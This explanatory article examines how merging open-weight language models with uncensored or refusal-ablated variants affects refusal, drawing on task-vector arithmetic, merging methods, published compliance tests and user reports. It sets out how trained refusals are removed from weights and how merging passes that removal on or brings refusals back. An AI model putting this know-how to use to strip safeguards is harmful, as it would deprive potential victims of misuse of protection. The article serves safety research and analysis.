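# Uncensoring Open-Weight Language Models by Merging Them with Uncensored Variants

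## Refusal training, uncensored variants and model merging

Model merging makes one neural network out of two or more by combining their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network outputs. People who run language models on their own computers merge them for many purposes, including to get a model that seldom refuses. They combine a model trained to decline harmful requests with a variant altered to answer them, then keep or publish the result. People share most of these models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models from companies and hobbyists.

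The practice depends on open-weight models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as those whose weights "are freely available for download". Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Someone who downloads Llama can change any of its weights, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude only exchanges text with a company's servers and never receives the weights.

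### Refusal is in the weights

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and it learns to refuse mostly in a later round of training. The big AI companies employ "legions of workers" to teach their models when and how to decline, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes the two usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgments of answers to train a second model, the reward model, then use its scores to train the language model to give answers people prefer. Direct preference optimization leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the preference data.

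Both methods adjust the same weights the model uses to write code and translate French, rather than adding a separate part for refusing. People call a model trained this way "aligned". The word has much wider uses, but the sense that matters for merging is "trained to refuse harmful requests".

Companies also use filters, separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer and block what they classify as harmful. A developer can release these filters with an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user with access to the model can trivially disable them. Trained refusal is harder to remove because it is part of the model's weights, but the user can change those too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates the safeguards of open-weight models as much easier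 to remove than those of closed ones.

A developer cannot take back an open release. Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because people who have downloaded the model can keep or modify their copies.

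Jailbreaking, unlike changing the weights, leaves the model as it was. The user words a prompt so that an aligned model answers a request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play, putting it in another language or encoding it in a cipher. The user has to repeat the trick in the next conversation, and a provider that learns of it can train against it or filter for it. A change to the weights is permanent, and anyone who copies the file copies the change. Sokhansanj makes this distinction and used it to design a test of modified models. Of the 50 test prompts, 47 were plain requests, because a model with altered weights should not need trickery. Defenses that look for suspicious prompts would not detect plain requests like these.

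### Two kinds of uncensored model

An uncensored model is a variant that someone has deliberately changed so that it seldom refuses requests, though Sokhansanj found that models with this label still refuse some. Two kinds matter for merging. The older kind, common since 2023, is a fine-tune (a model given further training on a smaller dataset) made with data from which refusals were removed. The newer kind is the refusal-ablated or "abliterated" model, whose weights have been edited directly to suppress the internal signal on which refusal depends. It appeared after Arditi and colleagues published their work on refusal in 2024.

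Neither kind needs merging. Ablation has become especially easy, and WYSU reported in May 2026 that automated tools could do it in as little as a few minutes. When a model is merged with an uncensored parent, someone has already removed refusal from that parent. The merge may pass that change on to a model that nobody had uncensored, even though no step of the merge looks for refusal and removes it.

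### Averaging two models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Take a single weight that has the value 0.80 in an aligned model and 0.20 in an uncensored one. If the two parents count equally, the merged model gets 0.50 in that position. If the aligned parent counts for three quarters, it gets 0.65. In general, with a share $a$ for parent A,

$$w_{\text{merged}} = a\,w_A + (1-a)\,w_B,$$

and the software repeats this for every one of the billions of weights. (Real parents usually lie much closer together than 0.80 and 0.20.) The merged model is as large as either parent and costs as much to run. That is the advantage over an ensemble, in which, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain, several models run side by side and a further step combines their predictions. More elaborate methods follow a curved path between the parents or discard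 some of the changes before adding up the rest.

Averaging the weights of two language models does not average their outputs, because the input passes through dozens of layers with nonlinear operations between them. The merged model's refusal rate may be close to either parent's instead of halfway between them. The merged model may also produce gibberish, which is the likely outcome for two arbitrary models.

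Averaging requires each weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other, so the parents must have the same architecture, with the same number of layers and the same dimensions in each. Copying whole layers from different models and stacking them, which hobbyists call "frankenmerging", avoids this requirement but does not average any weights.

Two networks with the same architecture may still not merge well, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, one that responds to questions and one that responds to insults. Swapping the units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so a second network trained from a different random start may well have learned them in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks then gives two units that each respond half to questions and half to insults, and the merged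 network can no longer tell them apart. Song and Zheng give the number of equivalent orderings for a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units as $(n!)^L$, which is about 13 trillion for two layers of ten units.

A common ancestor removes the problem. When two people fine-tune the same pretrained model, each unit starts with the same role in both copies, and fine-tuning moves the weights too little to reshuffle the roles. The two results also tend to stay in the same "basin", a region of weight space in which the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) remains low. One can then walk in a straight line from one model to the other without crossing a ridge of high loss, a property that researchers call linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng state a bound for the equal-weight average of two models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

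$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $L$ (no longer the number of layers) is a constant that limits how sharply the loss surface can curve. The extra loss from averaging grows no faster than the square of the distance between the parents, and that distance is small for fine-tunes of the same ancestor.

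On ordinary text, both parents have a low loss, so the average is low too, and the merged model still writes sensible prose. On harmful requests, the parents were trained toward opposite answers, so whichever answer counts as correct, one parent has a low loss and the other a high one. The average falls somewhere in between, which is little help in predicting whether the merged model will refuse.

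Some methods can merge unrelated models. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, presents one that maps networks with different starting points into a shared parameter space and then averages them. But Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, noted that such techniques were used much less than merging within one family. People therefore normally merge an uncensored Llama variant with other descendants of the same Llama model, and Hugging Face has a great many of those.

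### mergekit and the cost of a merge

Fine-tuning requires a dataset and, for larger models, expensive hardware. It can also damage the model's existing abilities. A basic merge combines two sets of weights with some arithmetic and needs no training examples. The main practical obstacle is memory, since an ordinary computer may not be able to hold the weights of several large models at once.

mergekit, the open-source toolkit that Goddard and colleagues built at the Florida company Arcee, gets around this by loading only the pieces needed for the operation at hand. It can work on a laptop with little memory and no graphics processor. The project's own page, Arcee's *mergekit*, lists more than a dozen merging methods, with the plain weighted average as the first. Users describe a merge in a short text file, which they can publish so that others can repeat or vary it, and they need no programming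 experience. By 2024 people had merged thousands of models with the toolkit.

Mergekit is also the standard tool for merges that include an uncensored model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models and their criminal uses, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 744 merged uncensored models and traced 538 of them to mergekit and another 42 to a tool derived from it.

A merged model can outperform both of its parents. Goddard and colleagues tested this with two descendants of Llama 2 7B: Meta's general chat model and Meditron, which had extra training on medical text. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the chat model scored 35.9% and Meditron 38.4%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 46.4% and 33.1%. A linear merge of the two scored 39.1% on the licensing exam and 48.4% on MMLU, and it beat both parents on the four other benchmarks. But a merge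 by DARE-TIES, which randomly drops part of each parent's changes, scored below Meditron on the licensing exam and below the chat model on MMLU. None of the six benchmarks measured refusals, although Meta had trained the chat model to refuse.

Results like those of the linear merge are hard to get from models that strangers have uploaded. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, merged random subsets of two to twelve, and scored the results on 16 standard benchmarks. Of the six methods they tried, only the oldest and simplest, which adds up the changes each fine-tune made to the base, reliably produced a model better than the base and all the individual fine-tunes. The gain was generally under one percentage point. Models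 merged with the other methods mostly scored close to the base model. Hobbyist merging is more like this than like the Meditron test, so there is little reason to expect it to improve general ability much. The study does not show whether a merge preserves one conspicuous trait, such as answering everything, because an average over 16 knowledge and reasoning tests would hardly reflect it.

### Why people merge with uncensored models

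Although ablation takes minutes, some developers merge models instead, and their recorded reason is usually that they want two things no single available model offers. Lin and colleagues read the descriptions, tags and configuration files that developers attach to their models. One developer had combined the reasoning ability of an ordinary aligned chat model with a second model's readiness to write immoral content. Another had merged two uncensored models with one built for reasoning. A third had merged six models, two of them uncensored, in three successive stages to make a model for role-play and storytelling. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, similarly describes merging as an uncensoring technique that blends uncensored models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning.

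Role-play and fiction come up often because a model that breaks off a violent or erotic scene to explain its guidelines is of little use to someone writing one. WYSU reports a wide range of other reasons for wanting a model without refusals. Security researchers want help with attacks they are trying to defend against, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of one ablation tool objects on principle to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. A user on a cybercrime forum wanted a model that would make scam calls. These reasons apply to uncensored models of every sort. People who merge models also want to keep another model's skills.

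Model descriptions on Hugging Face are evidence of what developers hoped for, but a developer who writes that a merge combines one parent's reasoning with the other's frankness may never have measured either. This hope assumes that a merged model approximates a balanced combination of its parents' abilities, an assumption that *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) identifies behind merging in general. The paper's experiment gives reason to doubt it, since one of the two merged behaviors largely displaced the other.

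To test the assumption for refusal, we need to measure how much of the reduced refusal remains after the merge. This means giving the aligned parent, the uncensored parent and the merged model the same set of harmful requests and comparing their compliance rates, the share of requests each one answers. Suppose the aligned parent answers 10 requests in 100 and the uncensored parent answers 90. A merged model that answers 50 has inherited half of the difference, and one that answers 85 has inherited nearly all of it. A merged model that answers 15 is, for practical purposes, still aligned.

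## What the arithmetic of merging predicts about refusal

Subtracting an aligned model's weights from those of its uncensored variant isolates the change that reduced refusal. The merge's effect on that difference determines how much of the reduction carries over to the merged model.

### A diluted copy of an earlier change

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named such a difference a "task vector". If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for a model's weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for its weights afterwards, the task vector is $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$, with one number for every weight. Anyone can add it to another model of the same architecture, at full strength or scaled by a factor $\lambda$:

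$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

This simple method works surprisingly well. When Ilharco and colleagues added the task vectors of two image-recognition tasks to one pretrained model, the result kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two models fine-tuned separately, one for each task.

Now let $\theta_A$ be an aligned model and $d$ the task vector of its uncensoring, so that the uncensored parent is $\theta_A + d$. Merge the two by weighted average, with share $a$ for the uncensored parent:

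$$(1-a)\,\theta_A + a\,(\theta_A + d) = \theta_A + a\,d$$

Both parents contain the ancestor's weights, so the merge keeps them in full. Only one parent contains $d$, the change made by uncensoring, so the merge multiplies $d$ by $a$. If uncensoring moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.502, an equal merge puts it at 0.501.

More often, the second parent is another descendant of the aligned model, $\theta_A + c$, where $c$ might encode a skill such as role-play. The weighted average is $\theta_A + (1-a)\,c + a\,d$. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) sets out the general form of this result, that averaging two models' weights is equivalent to averaging their task vectors. Increasing the uncensored parent's share, $a$, therefore reduces the share of the skill, $1-a$.

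Some uncensored models are derived from the raw pretrained model and never had refusal training. The algebra still holds, because $d$ can be the difference between any two models of the same architecture. But $d$ then also includes all their other differences, such as those in style and knowledge, so its size is a weaker measure of their difference in refusal.

### Two uncensored parents

Refusals could return even in a merge without an aligned parent. Suppose two people uncensor the same aligned model in different ways, and a third person averages the results:

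$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A + d_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A + d_2) = \theta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}d_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}d_2$$

The aligned ancestor is present in full, because both parents carry it, while each change is down to half.

Suppose the two changes have the same length $r$ and are orthogonal (at right angles). Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different image tasks were typically close to orthogonal. The merged model then lies about $0.71\,r$ from the ancestor, but it contains only half of each change that removed a parent's refusals. If half of one change is too little to stop the model refusing, and the two halves do not compensate for each other, the merged model refuses even though neither parent did.

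If the changes meet at an angle $\varphi$ instead, the merged model moves a fraction $(1+\cos\varphi)/2$ of the way along each. This fraction is 1 when the two changes are identical, 3/4 at 60 degrees and 1/2 at 90 degrees. Two uncensoring changes may meet at less than 90 degrees because they share a purpose, and the image tasks furthest from orthogonal were similar ones, such as two kinds of digit recognition. Two refusal ablations of the same model should overlap especially well, since both target the same internal signal, while two fine-tunes on different data probably overlap less.

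All of this is reasoning from the formula and not an experimental finding.

### Why half the change need not mean half the refusals

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the first few tokens often determine whether it refuses. As a toy calculation of the effect of dilution, suppose the log-odds of opening with a refusal are +4 in the aligned parent (a 98% chance) and −4 in the uncensored one (a 2% chance), and that they shift in strict proportion to each parent's share of the merge. A merge with a quarter share of the uncensored parent then has log-odds of +2 and refuses 88% of the time. If the software always picks the likelier opening, as it often does in tests, the merged model refuses every time, as its aligned parent does.

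Suppose a more thorough uncensoring had pushed the log-odds to −12. An equal merge would then have log-odds of −4 and answer 98% of the time, even though it contains only half the change. An equal merge can therefore preserve almost all of the drop in refusals or eliminate it, depending on how far the uncensoring pushed the log-odds beyond what was needed.

Tests on real models have found similar thresholds. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of four aligned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families in random directions by growing amounts. They gave each shifted model 80 harmful requests and counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The models refused about as reliably as before up to a certain distance, then refusal collapsed in almost a single step. But scores on knowledge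 questions were highest at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

Peng and colleagues called the region where refusal holds the "safety basin". *AsFT* (2025) turns the idea into a definition: the basin is the set of shifts $(\alpha, \beta)$ along two random directions $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$, within fixed limits, for which

$$S(\theta + \alpha \hat d_1 + \beta \hat d_2) \le S_{\text{threshold}},$$

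where $S$ is usually the compliance rate.

One of the tests by Peng and colleagues comes closer to a merge. They interpolated linearly between the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Meta's chat version, which amounts to a series of linear merges between a model without refusal training and one with it. Compliance again stayed flat near the chat model, so a small share of a non-refusing parent may make no visible difference. However, the pretrained model is an awkward stand-in for an uncensored one. When it received prompts in the chat model's format, it sometimes just repeated its instructions, and the phrase count recorded this as a refusal.

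The results for random directions need more caution, because a merge moves the aligned model along a specific direction, $d$. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared directions in Qwen2.5-7B. Refusal held up about as well along the change made by a benign official fine-tune as along a random direction. It collapsed quickly along the change made by ten steps of training on harmful examples, while scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. An aligned model therefore probably tolerates much less movement toward an uncensored variant than the width of its basin suggests. The curves do not show what fraction of the original change is enough to end refusal, because Chen and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same length before comparing them.

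Chen and colleagues also found that the sharp edges appear when scoring the answers a model generates, but that scores based on the probabilities the model assigns to answers change smoothly, as in the toy calculation. They do not think thresholds explain everything, though, because the wording of an answer often changes inside a basin while the answer stays correct.

Some of the addition carries over from a model's weights to its computation. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that when a model receives two task vectors at once, its internal features are close to the sum of the features of two models with one task vector each. But *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations and found that adding task vectors then gave significantly lower accuracy. Task arithmetic evidently relies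 partly on the network's nonlinear behavior, which does not change in simple proportion to the weights.

### How merging methods treat large and small changes

Dilution by the factor $a$ is specific to the weighted average, and other merging methods treat the parents' changes differently. To compare the methods, suppose uncensoring raised one weight by 0.0010 and the other parent's fine-tuning lowered the same weight by 0.0004.

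**Linear averaging** adds the parents' changes $\tau_i$ to the ancestor in proportion to their shares $a_i$, which sum to one:

$$\theta = \theta_A + \sum_i a_i \tau_i$$

With equal shares, the weight rises by 0.0003. Every change shrinks by the same factor, so larger changes remain larger after the merge. Song and Zheng warn that a model whose fine-tuning produced large changes can therefore dominate a merge with a more conservatively trained one.

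**SLERP**, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between two parents instead of a straight line:

$$\theta(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the parents' weights and $t$ is the share of the second parent. The arc is meant to keep the merged weights from shrinking. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so linear averaging makes the weights slightly too small overall. When $\Omega$ is tiny, the two fractions are almost exactly $1-t$ and $t$, and SLERP becomes a linear average. This is the normal case for models descended from one ancestor, because their weights differ so little. The implementation in *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) switches to the linear formula when two sets of weights are nearly parallel, and Choudhary and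 colleagues found that this happened in every layer of their merges. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) likewise treats the two methods as searching the same one-dimensional range when there are only two parents.

SLERP makes a real difference if one applies it to the task vectors rather than the full weights, as *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* does. At the midpoint between two orthogonal changes of equal size, it keeps 71% of each, while linear averaging keeps 50%. The two uncensored parents above would then be less likely to produce a model that refuses.

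**TIES**, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, treats large and small changes very unequally. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and resetting the rest to zero. For each weight $j$ it then chooses a sign, positive or negative, according to which direction has the larger total among the trimmed changes $\hat\tau_{i,j}$. Finally it averages only the changes that have this sign:

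$$\gamma_j = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i \hat\tau_{i,j}\Big), \qquad \tau_{m,j} = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j} \hat\tau_{i,j}, \qquad \theta = \theta_A + \lambda\,\tau_m$$

$S_j$ is the set of parents whose change has the sign $\gamma_j$. If both changes in the example survive trimming, the merge keeps only the positive one, and the weight rises by the full 0.0010 before the final scaling.

The average also leaves out zeros, so a parent that did not change a weight does not dilute the change of one that did. Merging an uncensored model with its own ancestor by TIES would therefore alter $d$ only through trimming and scaling. Uncensoring should survive such a merge well if it consists of a few large changes, but trimming could remove it if it consists of small changes to billions of weights. Yadav and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for eleven tasks performed about as well when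 they kept only the largest fifth of their changes. Whether the same is true of lost refusals would have to be tested.

**DARE**, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drops changes at random and enlarges the survivors to compensate:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{(1-m)\odot\tau}{1-p}, \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

DARE drops each change with probability $p$, whatever its size, and $\odot$ denotes weight-by-weight multiplication. If $p$ is one half, the surviving changes double. An equal average of the two parents then moves the example weight by +0.0006, +0.0010, −0.0004 or 0, depending on which changes survive. The mean is +0.0003, the same as for plain averaging, so DARE adds randomness without changing the expected dilution. It only prepares the task vectors, and a second method such as averaging or TIES has to combine them.

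Using DARE, Yu and colleagues could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes that ordinary fine-tuning made to a model's weights, with little loss of ability. Those changes were mostly smaller than 0.002. In models that had gone through further pretraining, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE failed. DARE might therefore damage a heavily retrained uncensored parent instead of only diluting its changes.

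### Other ways to change refusal through the weights

Fine-tuning, refusal ablation, subtraction and merging all add something to an aligned model's weights. They differ in where the addition comes from.

Fine-tuning finds the edit by training on examples, sometimes very few. After Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten harmful examples, its compliance rate on 520 harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%, measured by the same phrase count. When they trained the model on 100 harmful examples together with 100 safe ones, the rate stayed near zero. Refusal ablation needs no training because it computes the edit from the model's internal signals.

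Subtraction uses the difference between two existing models. Song and Zheng point out that subtracting the task vector of safety training from an aligned model can recover an unaligned one. Subtracting everything that chat training changed achieves little, because it gives back the pretrained model, which has not learned to chat and which the developer may have already published. Subtraction is useful for removing refusal only if the vector contains little besides safety training.

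In their language-model experiment, Ilharco and colleagues did the opposite of uncensoring and made a model safer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on highly toxic internet comments until 57% of its texts were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, and the share of toxic texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model still predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before. Using a random vector of the same size instead left the share at 4.8%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not just its size.

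In a merge, the addition comes ready-made from the uncensored parent. The result can equally be written from that parent's side. Since $\theta_U = \theta_A + d$,

$$\theta_A + a\,d = \theta_U - (1-a)\,d,$$

and the merge that weakens the aligned model's refusals also undoes part of the uncensoring. Researchers use this second effect to repair models that lost refusals during fine-tuning, and Song and Zheng list several methods for it, including one that merges only selected layers.

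### Three predictions

Compliance rates can test this reasoning. When one parent is aligned and the other uncensored, the merged model's rate should lie between theirs and rise with the uncensored parent's share, possibly in a sudden jump. A merged model that complied more often than both parents would contradict this prediction. This could happen if earlier fine-tuning had already brought the aligned parent close to the edge of its safety basin.

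If one parent's fine-tuning strengthened refusal and the other's weakened it, the merged model should behave more like the parent with the longer task vector, and TIES should exaggerate this effect. But the random vector in the GPT-2 experiment suggests that a large change should not have this effect if it is unrelated to refusal.

Merging two uncensored models can produce a model that refuses more often than either parent, so a test has to include their aligned ancestor as well. Refusals should return most often when the parents lost them through unrelated changes, and least often when both parents are ablated copies of the same model.

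## Counts and tests of merged models published on Hugging Face

People have published hundreds of merges with uncensored parents, and anyone could check the three predictions by testing those models alongside their parents. So far, researchers have counted the merges twice but tested only a few.

### Two counts and no trend

Lin and colleagues found 744 merges among 11,598 uncensored models (6.4%), in data that ran to July 1, 2025. In September 2026, 10a Labs reported 547 merges among 12,360 repositories (4.4%). A repository is a project page on Hugging Face, usually with one model on it. Most entries in both collections were compressed copies, which store an existing model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. Without these copies, merges made up about a quarter of the first collection and a seventh of the second.

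The two counts differ in too many ways to confirm the apparent decline. The earliest models in the first count date from March 2022, while 10a Labs covered January 2024 to early March 2026. Only the first count can therefore include merges from 2023, and only the second can include merges from the last eight months of the 10a Labs period.

The two groups also defined "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues included any model without effective safeguards, even raw pretrained models that nobody had trained to refuse. 10a Labs included only models whose safety behavior someone had deliberately changed. A merge of a chat model with a raw pretrained one could therefore meet Lin and colleagues' definition but not 10a Labs'.

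The two groups also classified models differently. Lin and colleagues used about 2,400 models of known status to train a neural network that inferred the status of the others from their links, such as shared parents or training data. Two people then read the models' descriptions and settings to determine how each developer had made the model. 10a Labs had GPT-5 assign each repository to a single category in one pass and did not measure its error rate. A model made by merging two models and then ablating the result fits two of those categories. Both groups relied on what developers disclose, so both counts probably omit merges that developers did not describe as merges. Neither group published monthly counts of merges, which are needed to show a trend.

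In late 2025 a developer released a tool that reduced refusal ablation to one command. According to 10a Labs, about 89 new uncensored models appeared each month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it, excluding merges and compressed copies. More than half of the new models in the first quarter of 2026 were made with the tool, and the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

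People who merge now have many more ablated parents to choose from, which could increase merging. But ablation could also reduce merging, because someone who only wants fewer refusals can ablate the aligned model directly, which is quicker and avoids the dilution that merging causes. The counts can't show which effect is larger.

Lin and colleagues distinguished 14 merging methods in their collection. SLERP was the most common, followed by DARE-TIES and Model Stock. Model Stock uses the angles between the parents' changes to set how far the merged model moves from the base model. For closely related parents, SLERP is nearly a weighted average, so dilution in proportion to each parent's share should be common among published merges.

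### Merged models next to their parents

To check their classification, Lin and colleagues tested 106 models. They drew twelve at random from each of four groups (fine-tuned, ablated, merged and compressed) and added the models the developers had started from. Every model received 55 harmful requests, five from each of eleven categories such as malware, fraud and physical harm. An answer counted as compliant if it contained none of 227 refusal phrases.

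| How developers made the uncensored model | Compliance of the starting models | Compliance of the resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.61% | 77.58% |
| Refusal ablation | 12.51% | 68.03% |
| Merging | 62.46% | 65.82% |
| Compression | 71.90% | 68.11% |

Fine-tuning and ablation each raised compliance by more than 55 percentage points, while merged models complied only 3.4 points more often than their parents. Compression, which is not supposed to affect refusals, lowered compliance by slightly more, 3.8 points. With twelve models in a group, differences this small are weak evidence of a real effect.

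The merges' compliance rates had little room to rise, because most of their parents were evidently uncensored already. Across the whole test, uncensored models complied with 69.29% of the requests and aligned models with 23.12%. At those rates, a group of parents that averages 62.46% would be about 85% uncensored. The test shows that merges of mostly uncensored models stay mostly uncensored, although two uncensored parents can in theory produce a model that refuses. It cannot isolate how much reduced refusal carries over into an aligned model. The averages could also hide large differences between merges, since some may have kept nearly all of a parent's compliance while others lost it.

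Lin and colleagues report that the parents of one merge complied with 47 (85.45%) and 26 (47.27%) of 55 requests, while the merged model complied with 32 (58.18%). The merged model therefore complied with 6 more requests than its less compliant parent, which is 29% of the 21-request gap between the parents. This fits the prediction that a merged model's compliance rate lies between its parents' rates but not necessarily halfway. However, neither parent was a typical aligned model, since even the less compliant one complied twice as often as the aligned models in the test.

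The merged model's compliance rate of 58.18% may be too low. Lin and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a second judge, which rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The merged model averaged 4.65, close to the more compliant parent (4.69) and far above the other (3.83). If that average covers all 55 answers, the 23 counted as refusals must have averaged above 4.1, even if the 32 compliant answers all scored 5. Real refusals could not score that high, so many of the 23 would have to be harmful answers with a disclaimer that matched one of the refusal phrases. The merged model would then be closer to its more compliant parent than 58.18% suggests. If GPT-4o's average leaves out the refusals, it does not conflict with the 58.18% figure.

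The phrase list can also miss refusals. Lin and colleagues took the 227 phrases from scripts that developers had used to delete refusals from training data. A model trained on data cleaned with these scripts has had less chance to learn those phrases, so it may refuse in different words and be counted as complying.

### A merge that outdid one of its parents

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj used GPT-5 rather than phrase matching to judge every answer. An answer counted as compliant if it fulfilled the request fully or in part, and nonsense and errors counted as non-compliant. GPT-5 and Sokhansanj agreed on compliance in 99.7% of 300 sampled answers. Across 50 requests, 20 modified models averaged 80.0% compliance, compared with 19.2% for 5 unmodified models.

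Most objections to the details would not eliminate the gap, but the averages are less reliable than they look. Sokhansanj's selection rule favored large and recent models from each family, so they are not a random sample of what people upload. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests, and the other four complied with 18% or less. Developers who merge with "aligned" parents may therefore start from quite different levels of refusal.

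The most compliant of all the models was a merge, which answered nearly every request. One of its parent models was also among the 20 and refused more often. Sokhansanj took this as a sign that merging can make uncensored models even less safe.

Sokhansanj tested only one of the merged model's parents, so the result does not show that the merge was more compliant than all of them. Such a result would be striking, because a weighted average of one aligned and one uncensored model should not be more compliant than both. An untested parent may have been just as compliant as the merge, in which case the merge inherited that compliance. Sokhansanj also describes the model as a product of both ablation and merging, and the test cannot separate their effects. Attributing the difference to merging would require compliance rates for every parent and for the merged model before any other change.

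The figures also depend on the version of the paper. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives the modified models' rate of compliance with unsafe requests as 74.1% in the September 2025 preprint, which 10a Labs cites, and 80.0% in the article published in *Future Internet* that October. The numbers above come from the October article. The journal published a two-page notice about the article on January 14, 2026, which Drexel University's catalog lists as an "annotation" but does not summarize.

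### User reports of returning refusals

Some people who merge models have instead ended up with a model that refuses. In *Refusals triggered via SLERP*, an undated Hugging Face thread copied on another site, Naphula describes a merge of two uncensored models. The test was whether a model follows an instruction even when the prompt allows it to decline. Both parent models passed, but the merged model began its answer with "I cannot assist with or encourage", and Naphula decided not to release it.

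Naphula also mentions that refusals returned when one of the same parents was merged with a third model, and took this as a sign that this happens even when the parents are fine-tunes rather than ablated models. Another merge Naphula mentions refused more often than either of the two models it apparently came from. One of those two seems to be the model Sokhansanj tested as a parent of the most compliant merge. If so, the same uncensored model has been a parent of one merge that refused less than it did and another that refused more.

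When two parents lost their refusals through different changes, merging dilutes each change, so refusals can return. Naphula's explanation is less specific, that something about merging, and SLERP in particular, reactivates refusals. The thread doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations because it contains no compliance rates and no test of the aligned ancestor. The parents in the first case also probably come from different releases of the same Mistral model, and differences between the releases may have disturbed the merge.

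That suspicion comes up openly in a second Hugging Face thread, *Partly broken*, about a merged model that was supposed to be uncensored. The model gave capable, uncensored instructions for some tasks, but for other sensitive prompts it refused, cut its answers short or repeated meaningless tags in a loop. The poster suspected the mixture of parents, which came from four releases of one Mistral model. If that is right, some of what users call refusal may be general damage to the model. The poster contrasted it with a merge made entirely from ablated parents. A reply called that merge "very uncensored", although it too sometimes stopped early, more often when the text was unsafe. This fits the expectation that refusals return least often when all the parents are ablated, but it is one user's impression of one model.

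A merge from August 2026 combined an aligned parent with an ablated one in equal parts. The hosting service's page for it, Featherless' *WichtelHui Qwen3.8 27B SLERP* (2026), reports that the merged model refused like the safe parent, while its abilities fell between those of the two parents. One would expect this pattern if refusal gave way only past a threshold and half of the uncensoring was too little to cross it. But refusal was tested on only two harmful prompts, both of which the ablated parent answered and the other two models refused. The parents also belong to different generations of Qwen and differ much more than two fine-tunes of one model would.

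All of these are anecdotes. People are more likely to open a thread when a merge surprises them than when it does what they wanted, so the threads can't be used to estimate how often refusals return. They do show that having one or even two uncensored parents does not guarantee an uncensored merge.

### Labels, removals and copies

Hugging Face does not check whether models refuse harmful requests before developers publish them. Lin and colleagues' data included 11,598 uncensored models, of which 1,916 (16.52%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audience", which warns visitors but leaves the model available. Moderators can delete a model, but they depend on users to report it. Lin and colleagues urged the platform to look for uncensored models itself.

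It is unclear whether uploading an uncensored model breaks Hugging Face's rules. Lin and colleagues treat it as a violation of the site's content policy. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, describes a narrower rule, which forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose developer had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same developer stayed up, including one that, according to the developer, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If Hugging Face decides such cases by advertised purpose, it is unlikely to remove a merge presented as a role-play model, however rarely the model refuses.

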